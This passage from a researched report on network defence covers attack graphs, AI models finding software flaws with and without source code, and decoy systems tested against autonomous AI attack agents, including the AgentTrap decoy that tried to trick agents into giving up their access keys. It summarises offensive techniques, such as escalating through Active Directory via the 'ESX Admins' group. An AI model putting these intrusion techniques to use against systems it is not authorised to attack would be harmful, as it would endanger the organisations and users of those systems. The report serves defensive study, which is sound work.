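The simplest rule, which was to look for the largest groups, isn't in the table because only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups could administer anything, so there was very little to remove. The second and third rules did better because they multiplied two figures, such as the number of people in a group and the number of machines it could administer. Combining two lists in this way removed about three quarters of the dangerous starting points, but still left almost six times as many as the graph did.

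The researchers calculated these results on the graph, assuming that the organisation makes every accepted change. They also judged the suggestions themselves, using guidelines developed with the organisation's administrators, and the administrators might have rejected more of them. The three hours don't include collecting the data, which relied on in-house systems that had taken several person-years to build. The results are still strong evidence that a defender can have all the relevant facts and be almost completely exposed until somebody connects them.

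### BloodHound gives both sides the map

Heat-ray never became a product. Andy Robbins said in *BloodHound*, a talk from October 2017, that Microsoft couldn't work out how to make money from it. At the time, companies hired Robbins to test their defences by breaking in, and he had helped create BloodHound, a free tool based on a similar idea. Released in 2016, BloodHound maps networks that use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, which most large companies have. Its first version needed only a few kinds of link, which showed who belonged to a group, who could administer a machine and who was signed in to it.

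The most important difference was that intruders could collect the data too. Any signed-in account can query Active Directory, so an intruder needs no special rights to list its groups and computers. With the payroll clerk's password, an intruder could download much of the map that Heat-ray had built from internal records. Robbins said that finding a route had taken his team two and a half weeks and now took an hour. Defenders had relied on intruders exploring slowly and making mistakes, and he thought there was now "almost no hope" for defenders.

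That was too gloomy, but BloodHound did undermine Lambert's claim that attackers have to learn a network piece by piece. In many companies, an intruder with a single password can see much of the network's structure. The defender's map can still be better in some ways. The example company can draw on a year of logins, while an intruder mostly sees who is signed in at the moment. Dunagan and colleagues noted that their database might contain paths an attacker would not discover, though they warned administrators not to rely on this. Above all, the company can draw the map before anyone breaks in, and it can remove links.

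An AI attacker can now find routes on such a network on its own. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports that one found two parallel paths to full control of part of a practice network, as in Lambert's example. A defender who closed only the path an attacker had used would leave the other open.

### How common the paths are

The most widely repeated recent figure is that about 70% of users in a company's Active Directory network have at least one path to Tier Zero, the accounts and machines that control all the others. SpecterOps (2025), which now develops BloodHound, gives this figure in a datasheet for the paid version. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) repeats it, describing it as a survey result and citing Atkinson, who works at SpecterOps, so the two sources are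 not independent. The firm sees many real networks, which is a reason to take the number seriously, but it also profits when the number is high, and its customers may differ from other companies.

Ngo also cites a 2020 survey by Enterprise Management Associates, which found that hired testers took full control of up to 82% of the networks they assessed. These were actual break-ins, which are stronger evidence than a path on an attack graph. But 82% is an upper figure, and companies that hire testers are not a random sample. Heat-ray's measurement has a clearer method than either figure, but it covers one organisation nearly twenty years ago.

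If the 70% figure is roughly right for an average company, an intruder who steals the passwords of three random users has a 97% chance of getting at least one account with a path to Tier Zero. SpecterOps says that its customers often reduce their exposure by over 30% in the first month. If that means the share of users with a path falls from 70% to 49%, the intruder still has an 87% chance. The early improvement helps much less against an intruder who can try several accounts. SpecterOps also says that one customer removed every path to Tier Zero within about six months.

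Attack paths also come back after defenders remove them. Ngo blames everyday configuration mistakes and administrators who sign in to ordinary machines with powerful accounts. A single login can create a link that no permission review would find. SpecterOps describes the opposite case, companies where every user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because the users never used those rights, so telemetry would have shown nothing unusual until an intruder arrived.

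A survey of more than 500 security decision-makers, commissioned by SpecterOps (2026) from the research firm Omdia, suggests that more companies are checking for attack paths. Some 35% said they had fully implemented software for managing attack paths through accounts, up from 21% in 2025. But only 39% evaluate their paths continuously, according to SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity Attack Path Management* (2026), so the rest may be relying on outdated maps. The respondents were describing their own work, and SpecterOps sells this kind of software.

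### Games on attack graphs

An attack graph can also help a company decide where to look for an intruder. In a game called Cut-the-Rope, the intruder is already somewhere on the graph and moves towards the target at random times. The defender doesn't know where the intruder is and checks one place at a time. As in the security games of the previous section, the defender does best by choosing where to check at random, with calculated odds.

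An intruder's chance of reaching an asset before the defender's first check depends heavily on its speed. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the intruder crosses an average of two links between checks. The number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that happen independently at a steady rate. At that speed, an intruder starting at Lambert's terminal server, four links from the asset, has about a 14% chance of arriving before the first check. If it moves twice as fast, the chance rises to 57%. Making the route two links longer lowers the chance at this faster speed to 21%. So a company that can't remove a route can still gain time by lengthening it, but the extra time helps only if the company checks the right places.

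Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work mostly at Alias Robotics, which makes the AI security agent they tested. Their system has a language model read the agent's logs, draw a graph of what the agent has found and solve the game, and then gives the agent a short summary. In 44 attempts to break into a test machine, the agent succeeded 42.9% of the time with the summary and 20.0% without it. With so few attempts, that gap could easily be luck. Still, attackers plausibly also gain from turning a list of findings into a graph. In contests where each side had to attack and defend at once, a team whose attacking and defending agents shared one graph won 55% of the time, compared with 15% for a team whose agents had separate graphs.

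These games assume a fixed graph and a defender who can carry out the best plan. Ngo tries to relax both assumptions. In one of his models, defenders place decoys on a network whose links appear and disappear as people sign in and out, to gain as much time to respond as possible in the worst case. In another, an algorithm proposes links to remove, and an administrator is asked about each in turn. The aim is to cut every path with as few questions as possible. He shows that the exact versions of all his problems are computationally intractable, so large companies have to settle for good approximate answers. This is a modest drawback, since Heat-ray's results were also approximate, and it probably matters less than whether the administrator agrees to remove the links.

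### Where a list is enough

Lists are still useful to defenders, and Lambert's saying goes too far if it means otherwise. Jasmine Henry of JupiterOne questioned the saying in a July 2022 talk, using data from 1,300 organisations, a sample the firm later extended to 2,285. JupiterOne sells graph-based tools for keeping track of computers, so it had little commercial reason to defend lists. In a summary of the research on the firm's website, *Preliminary research on attack surface reveals use cases*, Hartland (2022) says that basic measures such as two-factor login and database encryption can greatly reduce an organisation's exposure. A company can check these with a list, because whether a database is encrypted doesn't depend on which other machines connect to it. Hartland adds that defenders can't find some attack paths without knowing how their assets relate to each other.

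The study's numbers are less helpful than that distinction. Lee (2022), in *Boston events recap*, reports that 93% of assets are four to six steps from the public internet and that defenders delete 67% of attack paths each month, based on an analysis of 880 million paths. But JupiterOne's *A Tacky Graph and Listless Defenders* describes the 880 million as "triplets", each made up of two items and the link between them, so deleting one may not cut any attack path. The same page counts 329 million deleted triplets, or 37% of the total, and doesn't explain how that fits with 67% a month. Many of the deletions may be cloud machines that people switched off in normal work. Lee also gives the median age of an unresolved security finding as about 384 days, which doesn't suggest that defenders clear two thirds of their problems every month.

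*Attack surface and attack paths research* (Hartland, 2022) reports that paths to critical assets are often less varied than paths to other assets, and that critical assets are no better connected than other assets. Hartland calls these results preliminary. If they hold up, a defender may need to cut fewer kinds of link around its most valuable machines than the total number of paths suggests.

Lists also work well when a network is in very bad shape. Robbins describes organisations that make every user an administrator and use the same local administrator password on every workstation. An intruder who gets into one machine can then get into all of them. A graph of such a network would connect everything to everything else, so the company would learn nothing from it beyond the fact that the password is shared. The example company should fix problems like this from a list before it buys software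 to graph its network. Graphs become more useful once the obvious problems are gone and only a few odd combinations remain, such as a backup account that can open the database.

### Links missing from the map

A graph can mislead a defender if the records behind it are incomplete. Sommestad and Sandström tested this with MulVAL, a well-known attack-graph program, on 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. They gave it accurate information about users and firewalls, and results from a commercial scanner for known software flaws. Two Swedish teams, one of defence researchers and one of military security specialists, then attacked the machines for 48 hours using only publicly available tools.

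| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over by the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Full control impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

A defender who had protected only the machines that MulVAL marked as possible targets would have missed 34 of the 40 that attackers compromised. The scanner had not reported the flaws that attackers used on those 34, but adding those flaws to the data corrected only seven of the predictions. MulVAL treated a flaw that an attacker can use over a network as giving only limited control of a machine, and several of these gave full control. When the researchers corrected that as well, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes. If they counted even limited control as a success, it also marked as possible targets most of the machines that had survived, so the corrected map would have been little help in choosing what to protect first.

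The test was harsh in some ways. Attackers who fail within 48 hours might succeed in a month, so some of the 74 apparent false alarms may have been correct. A single missed flaw accounted for 24 of the compromised machines, so the errors were far from independent. The networks were also unusually old and vulnerable, although well-known flaws should have been easier for the scanner to detect.

Graphs of accounts and permissions, such as Heat-ray's and BloodHound's, use better data than flaw scanners provide. A scanner infers flaws from outside, whereas Active Directory's group membership records are the ones the network uses to control access. Heat-ray also took its login records from the central server that issues login tickets, so a compromised workstation couldn't hide who had signed in to it.

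Even these graphs can't include a link that appears in no record. Lambert's post mentions people who use the same password on two otherwise unconnected networks. The company knows both accounts exist, but it may have no way of knowing that their passwords match. An intruder who has stolen the password to one account can try it on the other.

An attack graph built from complete records can still miss a path if nobody understands what the records mean. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one physical server. An ESXi server connected to Active Directory gave full control to any group named "ESX Admins", even if the company had never created such a group. Anyone with permission to create groups could therefore make one with that name, join it and take over the server. SpecterOps found real networks in which very large groups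 of ordinary users had a path to "ESX Admins". A company could have had a perfect record of who was allowed to create groups and which servers ran ESXi, but its attack graph would not have linked the two until someone discovered how ESXi treated the name.

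## Experiments on finding flaws with and without source code

Somebody had to study ESXi itself to discover that it treated one group name specially, because a company's records of its accounts and groups would not have shown this. A program's owner can study it using the source code, and recent experiments with AI models give some idea of how much having the code helps.

### What the code adds

Suppose the example company has written a web page that takes an invoice number from a customer's browser and fetches that invoice from the database. A tester with the code can follow the number through each function to the database query and see whether any step checks that the invoice belongs to the person asking. Without the code, a tester can only change the number and see what comes back, which works if the tester knows the page exists. The code also shows pages that no link leads to. The configuration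 shows which account the page uses to reach the database, and so how much an intruder would gain by taking over the page.

A tester who has the code can also build an instrumented copy of the program, with extra checks or measurements. Many memory-handling errors do no visible harm on most runs, so an outsider may trigger one and never notice. An instrumented copy can stop at the first such error and report where it happened. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* describes another use, in which an AI model had to find a sound file that would crash an audio program. The model exposed one of the program's internal values and searched for a file that pushed the value above 128, so it didn't have to understand the audio format. The tester can also fix the code, rebuild the program and check that the fix stops the attack without breaking anything else.

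Microsoft's AI scanning system produced a crash for 96.5% of the flaws in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws that comes with source code and a description of each flaw. Some of the crashes came from flaws other than the intended one. Of the 52 flaws it missed, the system had located 34 but couldn't build an input to prove they existed, had wrongly dismissed ten, and had failed to find eight.

### The same models with and without source

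*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It uses 132 recent flaws in open-source applications, each of which lets somebody do something the application's own rules should forbid. For example, a user who was only supposed to read data could create an access token with an administrator's powers. Each of six AI systems attempted each flaw twice, once with only the running application and once with a read-only copy of the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

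| AI model | Found without source | Found with source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| All six | 11.1% | 18.1% |

Every system did better with access to the source code. The researchers had removed product names and other clues so that the models couldn't identify a published flaw from their training data. This makes the test a fair approximation of finding flaws in software that a company wrote itself.

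Defenders probably benefit more than the percentages suggest. Together, the six systems found 63 flaws: 58 with source and 41 without it, including 36 found both ways. An owner who ran all six with source and fixed everything they found would have left only five of the 41 flaws that the same systems found without it. If the two sides found flaws independently, as Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, about 23 would have been left. The number is lower because similar tools find many of the same flaws. But this calculation assumes that the attacker has the same models as the defender and makes one attempt with each. When the researchers added stronger models and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt on ten flaws that no system had found, they recorded five successes without source and three with it.

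Attackers can also use general knowledge in place of source code. On 20 of the flaws, putting the product names back raised the success rate from 21% to 41%. Yang and colleagues chose those 20 as a mix of earlier successes and failures, so the gain isn't directly comparable with the gain from source code, but it is at least as impressive. Such knowledge could help attackers against the example company, since most of its software has a well-known name.

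The most common reason for failure, in 35% of the failed attempts, was that the model failed to identify who should be forbidden to do what. Source code may not help much with this, because the flaw is often that nobody wrote the rule into the code. In one application, a collaborator with read-only access could obtain an unpublished release. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in that application but did not identify that the release was supposed to be private. The people who run an application usually know these rules. The experiment didn't test whether giving the rules to the models would help, but I would be surprised if it didn't.

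XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven attempts to break into customers' websites, has tested several models on known flaws in open-source applications. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better without source code than GPT-5 did with it. OpenAI released the two models less than nine months apart, so a defender that tests its code with last year's model could lose the whole advantage of having the source to an attacker using this year's. With source code, GPT-5.5 did so much better that the benchmark was no longer useful. Some of GPT-5.5's success may come from having memorized the flaws in training, since XBOW doesn't say it hid the product names.

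XBOW also tried Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. Yet taking away the live website hurt Mythos Preview's results more than taking away the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. XBOW has a commercial interest in this result because it sells tests of live websites. But *SWE-Test* (2026) also found that running the program helped. In its tasks, a model must predict inputs for real C and C++ programs, and feedback from running the program raised the average success rate of seven AI setups from 19.3% to 36.4%.

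As in Aitel's exchange with Swire, an attacker can get this feedback privately from software it can run itself, but to get it from the example company's invoice page, the attacker must send requests that the company can record.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test whether AI systems could find and patch flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked with the full source code of real C and Java projects, 54 million lines in all, to which the organisers had added 63 artificial flaws. Together the systems found 54 of these flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The average patch in the final took 45 minutes.

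The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for such flaws. All 11 patches were in Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. After the final, DARPA offered prizes for further work on important software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per successful task, but a task could be a single team's proof, patch or report, and several teams often worked on the same flaw. According to the slides, total spending on computing and AI models was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws the teams found. This is still cheap for a serious flaw. No systems in the competition worked without source code, so the results can't show how much of the teams' success came from having it.

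### Owners who scan their own systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an experiment closer to the example company's situation. Staff spent two weeks using AI models to look for mistakes in a test copy of the institute's own cloud research platform. They assumed an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted to reach other people's data.

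The staff first gave a coding agent the platform's private source code and asked for a security review. This method was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it also took the most human time because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. Some reported flaws were deliberate choices, and others were harmless because of a protection elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes the same experience at several security companies, where models did best alongside experienced researchers.

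In the other two methods, an agent explored the running platform, either alone or with a researcher approving each step. Both methods found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. One model found it for under £150. The engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. As with the attack paths in the previous section, the system's owner had every relevant setting on record.

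One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. More advanced monitoring, which included a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials. The test copy had the same detection as the real platform, so the basic system would presumably also have missed a real intruder using these methods. AISI doesn't report whether anyone would have acted on the advanced monitoring's alerts in time.

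The UK government publishes much of its source code, and in a larger pilot, teams from nine public organisations scanned that code with AI models for a month. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that they spent £13,000 on the models and identified 407 weaknesses, about £32 each. The worst would have let an outsider run code or get past a login. In one case, anyone could have posted a specially written comment on a proposed code change to run commands on the machine that builds a government service.

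An attacker could have run the same scans. But the departments could judge the results better, because they knew where another safeguard already covered a weakness, and they could fix the flaws. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The next phase will extend the scans to closed code, where the departments will have a further advantage because only they will have the source.

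### When the attacker has only the compiled program

For open-source components, attackers and defenders read the same code, as in Anderson's symmetry argument. Most other products reach customers as compiled programs, which are machine instructions without most of the source code's names and comments. Tools called decompilers can reconstruct something like the source, but understanding the result used to take rare skill. Doria (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, finds that the best AI agents now understand compiled programs about as well as skilled people do. A richer reconstruction of the code helped weaker models a lot but made no detectable difference to the most advanced ones.

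XBOW's testers were also impressed by how Mythos Preview reasoned about compiled code, including unusual firmware, but Ziegler gives no success rates. Success rates are available from tests of later models. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 12 compiled parts of Windows without hints about where to look.

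| AI model | Different flaws found | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | $11 |

Each of these flaws crashes Windows, and for some of them a crash is the worst an attacker could cause. Across all their experiments, the researchers found 146 flaws that could still be triggered in a version of Windows released nine months after the one they tested. Microsoft hadn't fixed them by then, even though it has the source code and scans it with AI.

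Kim and colleagues couldn't test the models on Microsoft's source code, but they did run tests with less information. In a single run without symbols, the names of functions and data that make compiled code easier to follow, GPT-6 Sol found 44 flaws instead of an average of 70. The whole drop came from programs that handle file systems. Without a decompiler and related tools, the model found only 23. So information about the code helps even a very capable model, but in these tests, tools that anyone can get helped more.

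Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than triggering it. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, gave AI agents 100 compiled programs with known flaws, along with the fixed version of each. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, triggered the right flaw in 88% of cases but took control of the program in only 20%. Claude Opus 5 triggered the right flaw in 85% and took control in 6%. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models now find over 85% of the flaws in CyberGym, where they have the source code. The two tests draw their tasks from the same collection but give different hints, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that models find flaws about as well without the source code.

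Whoever compiles a program can also switch on standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit. With these on, Codex repeated only two of its 20 earlier successes. Part of that drop may be chance, because the researchers retested only the successes. Still, the protections seem to have hindered the attacker more than the lack of source code did.

### From finding to fixing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and reports flaws to the people who maintain the code. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves some of the figures from May.

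| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Many of the reports were recent, so the share will probably keep rising. But many flaws never get reported. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had then gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says it also has confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. It sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check.

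The project's most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 added since September, based on entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German website about AI, points out that the total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) recorded that total as 421 in September, so fixing has been slow but has continued.

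Garrity's criticism of the reports themselves is more convincing. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says that 94.2% of checked findings are real, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he went through, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Each wrong report takes up time a maintainer could have spent on a real one. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports.

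AI could write the fixes too, but so far it often writes them badly. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Many closed only some of the routes, or passed the tests without removing the cause. The AI Cyber Challenge had better results, but its flaws were mostly artificial, and a flaw counted as patched if any of the seven teams patched it.

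Glasswing's public figures don't include the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own closed code, where the advantage of knowing the system should be greatest. An owner can ask the programmer who wrote the code whether a report is right, and doesn't have to persuade an outsider to act on it. The British departments' success in fixing their critical flaws fits this, although they had far fewer to fix.

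Murphy and Stone's warning that a fix can help attackers also applies when the fix is released only as a compiled program. On 20 of their tasks, Wijayadi and colleagues found that Codex took control of two programs when it had only the old version and five when it had both the old and fixed versions. The numbers are small, but attackers can use this kind of comparison against any customer who hasn't installed an update. The example company's invoice page runs only on the company's own servers, so the company can fix it in one place, and an attacker never gets a copy of either version to compare.

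## Experiments with decoys and changing configurations

The example company controls the servers that run its invoice page, so it can add decoys and change configurations as well as fix the page. It could put a fake refunds page beside the invoice page, leave a fake database password in a settings file, or move the backup system's login page every night. An intruder can't learn from product manuals which password is fake, because the company made it up.

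Knowing which database is real helps a company little if everything an intruder finds is genuine. It becomes valuable when half of what the intruder finds is fake or out of date, because only the company can tell the two halves apart. The fakes help only if they are convincing or the company notices when somebody accesses one.

### Professional testers and fake machines

The best evidence about human attackers comes from an experiment on more than 130 professional testers, whom organisations hire to break into their networks. *The Tularosa Study* (2019) sets out the design and describes the experiment as the largest of its kind on such testers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results, based on 123 of the participants.

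Each tester worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attack on them failed. The researchers also told about half of the testers that there might be deception on the network, whether or not it contained decoys. They randomly assigned testers to the four resulting groups. EternalBlue, in the last column, is a well-known attack on Windows that worked on several of the real machines.

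| Group | Testers | Successful attacks reported, average | EternalBlue attempts on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Testers reported far fewer successes when there were decoys. Thirteen testers without decoys downloaded valuable files, compared with six testers with decoys, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the groups with decoys, 52% of the commands that named a particular machine named a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so the testers did about as well as if they had picked targets at random. Only one of them correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys.

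The decoys still worked when testers were warned about them. Warned testers set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers, apparently because some went looking for the deception. They tried to log in to decoys less often, but they also made the fewest attempts of any group to use the EternalBlue exploit on real machines. Warning testers about decoys when there were none had no statistically significant effect, although those testers reported far fewer successes on average. Some of them still blamed their failures on traps that didn't exist.

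Every tester who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so a company that acted on the first alarm could in principle have stopped them all. However, the test network had no defenders and no ordinary users. In a real company, an inventory program that contacts every machine each night would set off the same alarms until somebody configured the decoys to ignore it. The testers also had one day for work that more than half of them said usually takes at least a week, and they risked nothing by being careless. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues made many comparisons and left out those that showed no difference, so the borderline results should be treated with some caution. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appears at several stages of the attack.

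### Moving addresses and routes

Moving-target defence has less evidence behind it, and more of the burden falls on ordinary users. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small network with a public web server, an internal application server, a database and an employee's workstation. The defence changed the traffic routes between them at fixed intervals, such as every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The attacker knew that the network used a moving-target defence, but didn't know the network's layout or when the routes would change.

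With short intervals, attacks succeeded between 4% and 20% of the time, depending on the type of attack, and took between 160 and 311 seconds to finish. Farhad and colleagues report that service was not interrupted, delays on the network's internal routes were shorter, and the network carried up to 30.9% more data, presumably because changing the routes spread the load. But their network had only one employee workstation, so it is a poor guide to what users of a real network would notice.

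A 4% success rate is reassuring only if something stops the attacker from trying again. If each attempt is independent and nobody is watching, an attacker has an 87% chance of getting in at least once in 50 attempts, which would take a little over four hours at 311 seconds each. As in the example of the hidden login page, changing the configuration delays the attacker, but this helps only if the company uses the extra time to respond.

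*Empirical Assessment of Network-based Moving Target Defense Approaches*, an earlier study by Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives a better idea of the drawbacks. The researchers hired attackers to target an imitation company network whose machines kept changing addresses. They measured the effect on users through a share-trading program that ran across several servers. Letting every machine reach every other one would have needed about 2*n*² forwarding rules for *n* machines, or two million for the example company, and the network would have had to replace them at every change. The researchers therefore allowed workstations to connect to servers but not to each other.

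That restriction would inconvenience anyone who shares files directly with a colleague. It is also a strong defence by itself, because it removes many of the links in an attack graph. If a company adopted the whole arrangement and then suffered fewer break-ins, the blocked connections might explain more of the drop than the changing addresses. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also warn that changing addresses can make faults harder to trace and outages longer.

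Attackers may also learn the pattern of movement. Help Net Security's *Moving target defense must keep cyber attackers guessing* describes later tests by Sandia and Purdue University of how quickly machine learning could break such a defence. The suggested solution was to change the pattern before a machine could learn it. A more durable solution, in the spirit of Kerckhoffs, is to derive each new address from a secret key by a sound method, so that an attacker could not predict the next address even after watching the changes for a year.

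### Decoys that AI agents walk past

The Tularosa testers explored a whole network. An AI agent that finds a quick way to its goal may never look at the decoys.

In a small experiment in *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) placed a fake backup file and a fake internal service beside a real weakness, a page that leaked a working key. A small AI model read the key and took the protected records in six requests without touching either decoy. Ghifiardi then tried three versions of the system, and a different small model made 20 attempts on each.

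| What was at the leaking page | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key that raised an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft, so the fake key couldn't prevent any more, but it did let the defender identify who was attacking. Many studies compare decoys only with an undefended system, and that comparison would have attributed all 20 prevented thefts to the decoy. The models here were tiny by current standards, and they faced a single weakness that the defender already knew about. Decoys are most useful against attackers who exploit leaks that a company hasn't found and so can't remove.

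Two larger projects left an undiscovered flaw open and tried to draw agents away from it. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) put a fake page beside one with a real database flaw. As an agent attacked the fake page, an AI model adjusted the replies to make the page look more promising, and eventually tried to trick the agent into handing over its own access key. The researchers ran eight attack programs three times with each of two AI models. The real data was reached in 95.8% of attempts without a defence and 79.2% with AgentTrap.

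With the trap, successes fell from 46 in 48 attempts to 38. Two of the attack programs accounted for six of the eight lost successes. Claude Code succeeded every time with or without the trap, and it refused to give up its key because it identified the request as attempted theft. Results depended on the attack program as well as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, failed in all three attempts with one program and succeeded in all three with another.

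*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did much better. It advertised a maintenance login in places that attackers routinely check. The login led to a fake computer that grew as the attacker explored it. If an agent opened a settings file that didn't exist yet, a small AI model wrote one to fit what the agent had already seen, and the system kept a record so that the file stayed the same afterwards.

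The tests paired each of 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real flaws, with each of four AI models, and gave each of the 60 pairs three attempts. The models broke into the real application in 29 pairs, both without a defence and with 13 fixed decoys in place. Cowrie, a ready-made fake computer, reduced the number to 19, and AgentSnare reduced it to zero. The models ignored six of the fixed decoys because they were irrelevant to what the models were trying at the time, and abandoned another five after one or two checks.

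The difference between 79.2% and zero probably has as much to do with the tests as with the decoys. AgentTrap guarded a flaw that almost every attempt found. AgentSnare's applications were harder, and each attempt was limited to 200 actions, about half of which the agent spent on the fake computer. An agent that loses half its actions can still find a flaw that takes only a few, but it may run out before it finds a difficult one. Since AgentSnare leaves the real flaw reachable, an attacker allowed ten times as many actions might well come back to it.

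### Sending the attacker to a copy

In November 2026, Roh, Ryu and colleagues, in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a defence that uses decoys to identify an attacker and then sends everything that attacker does to an isolated copy of the application. This defence doesn't depend on the attacker preferring the decoys.

Before any attack, one AI agent reads the application's source code and settings, tries out a test copy, and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. A second agent uses the list to plan fake pages, misleading hints and honeytokens. Automatic checks reject a plan if it changes how the real application behaves. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

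During the attack, a simple program called a router stands in front of the application and uses fixed rules to decide whether each visitor reaches the real application or the copy. A visitor who sends something that looks like an attack, or requests too many pages that don't exist, becomes a suspect but still reaches the real application. The router confirms the visitor as an attacker if they touch a decoy, use a honeytoken, or appear to attack one of the places the planner listed. From that request onwards, the router sends them to the copy, which has its own storage and a fake secret, and gives no sign of the switch.

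The researchers tried this on all 40 of CVE-Bench's critical tasks and on 20 new ones they built afterwards. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had already used in real intrusions. In these tests, ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application broken into, no defence | Real application broken into, with defence | Only the copy broken into |
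|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

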